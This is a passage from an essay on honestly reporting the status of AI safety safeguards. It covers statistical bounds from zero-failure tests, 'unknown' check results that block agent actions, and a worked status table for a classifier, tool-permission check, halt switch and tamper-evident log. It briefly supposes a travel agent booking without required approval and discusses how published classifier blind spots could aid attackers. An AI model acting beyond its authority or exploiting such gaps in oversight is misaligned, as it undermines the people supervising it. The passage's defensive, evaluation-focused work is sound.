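A report that marks each component only as pass or fail has to treat missing evidence as either good or bad evidence. In Srivastava's invented example, a program is supposed to block refunds above a limit, and the highest tolerable failure rate is 10%. The program blocks all 25 forbidden refunds in the first test and all 60 in the second. A report that counted failures would show a pass both times, but the first result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 13.7% and the second with one of up to 6%. Srivastava therefore marks the claim "unresolved" after the first test and "supported" after the second, and uses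 a third label, "refuted", for claims that the evidence contradicts.

An "unknown" result is just as important when several checks are combined. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for testing AI agents that act on people's behalf. Before an agent takes an action with real consequences, each required check returns "pass", "fail" or "unknown". Any failure blocks the action. An unknown result never counts as a pass, and it makes the agent wait or ask someone with the authority to decide.

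They also reject a single overall score and instead report seven separate judgements, including whether the agent achieved its goal, whether it stayed within its authority, and how much supervision it needed. If a travel agent booked exactly the right trip without the required approval, it might score perfectly on six of the seven, and a simple average would give it 86%. Reporting the judgements separately keeps the violation visible. So far the team has released examples and a limited program for checking some of the rules, but no evaluation of the method.

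Finer scales also have drawbacks. Assessors can spend longer arguing about whether a technology is at level 5 or 6 than they would need to describe the test. People also calculate with levels as though they were measurements. For example, averaging a finished engine at level 9 with an untried fuel at level 1 gives level 5, which describes neither of them.

A few strictly defined statuses seem best for most purposes, with the evidence beside them for readers who need more detail. The report should record a company's decision to release a product separately, because that decision doesn't resolve an open claim, even though the company may have good reasons for it.

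### The finished example

Suppose the company with the AI assistant replaces its announcement with a table in April 2026, a month after its safety team tested the classifier.

| | Request classifier 2.1 | Tool-permission check 1.4 | Halt switch | Externally checkable log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claim** | Misses fewer than one in 1,000 dangerous requests | Refuses tools the user has not allowed | Stops everything the assistant is doing | Lets outsiders detect altered records |
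| **Status** | Tested | Built but not evaluated end to end | Built but not evaluated end to end | Specified only |
| **Connected** | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| **Evidence** | No misses in 3,000 dangerous requests | Passed unit tests with made-up calls | Code review | Design review |
| **Conditions** | Single messages in English, of the kinds in the test set | Check run alone, with the kinds of call tried | Never run in the service | Assumes an outsider keeps the hourly hashes |
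| **Independence** | Separate team under the same managers | The programmers who wrote it | Colleagues of the programmer | Colleagues of the designer |
| **Expiry** | 30 September 2026, or any change to the classifier or its language model | Any change to the check; recheck the connection when adding a tool | Any change to the code | Any change to the design |
| **Cannot support** | That the service blocks what the classifier flags, or that false alarms are rare | That the assistant never acts without permission | That the switch would stop anything today | That anyone could detect an alteration today |

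The last row uses an idea from Butt and colleagues. It is probably the most useful row, because it shows that the company has published nothing about how often the classifier flags harmless requests.

The original announcement was "our four-layer safety system has been validated". A headline that the table does support is:

"Two of our four planned safeguards are running, and we have not yet tested them together."

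The text below it could continue:

"In March 2026, our safety team sent our request classifier 3,000 dangerous requests, each a single message in English, and it flagged every one. We have tested our tool-permission check only on its own. Our halt switch is not connected yet, and we have designed our log but not built it."

If a marketing department dislikes this headline, it could choose a narrower one that is true and sounds impressive, such as "Our classifier flagged all 3,000 dangerous English requests in an in-house test". The table should still be close by, so that readers don't mistake a claim about one safeguard for a claim about all four.

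The table also makes progress easy to report. In May, the company tested the permission check end to end, and none of 40 unauthorised requests to the email and file tools led to an action. If the company had decided beforehand to accept a failure rate of up to 10%, it could now mark the check "tested" for requests of that kind to those two tools, because 40 trials without a failure put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 7%. If it had promised at most one failure in 1,000, the check's status would not change. In both cases, the halt switch and the log would keep their current statuses.

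### Could an honest table help attackers?

The company's security staff might object to publishing the full table. It is useful to customers, but attackers could also learn from it that the classifier was tested only in English and that the company can't yet stop the assistant with its halt switch.

The classic argument for publishing a security system's design comes from Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns how it works. Designers should plan for attackers who know the system. But a good cipher still has a secret key to protect it once its design is known, while a classifier that misses requests in some language has no similar protection. Kerckhoffs's principle is therefore a good reason to publish the log's design, but a weaker reason to publish a list of the classifier's blind spots.

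Software companies usually deal with this by controlling when they disclose a flaw. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally gives a vendor 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Anthropic similarly disclosed the gap in its biological classifiers about four months after closing it. The halt switch might take only an afternoon to connect, so the company should do that before publishing. If a weakness will take a year to fix, the company can give the full table to auditors and regulators and publish a less detailed version.

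The shorter version can leave out which languages the classifier handles badly, how much traffic a monitor samples, or which route lacks a check. The company should acknowledge that something is missing and must not claim more than the full table supports. "We tested the classifier on some of the languages our customers use" gives an attacker little help and still warns a customer. If the company shortened this to "we tested the classifier", it would be using secrecy to make its evidence look better.
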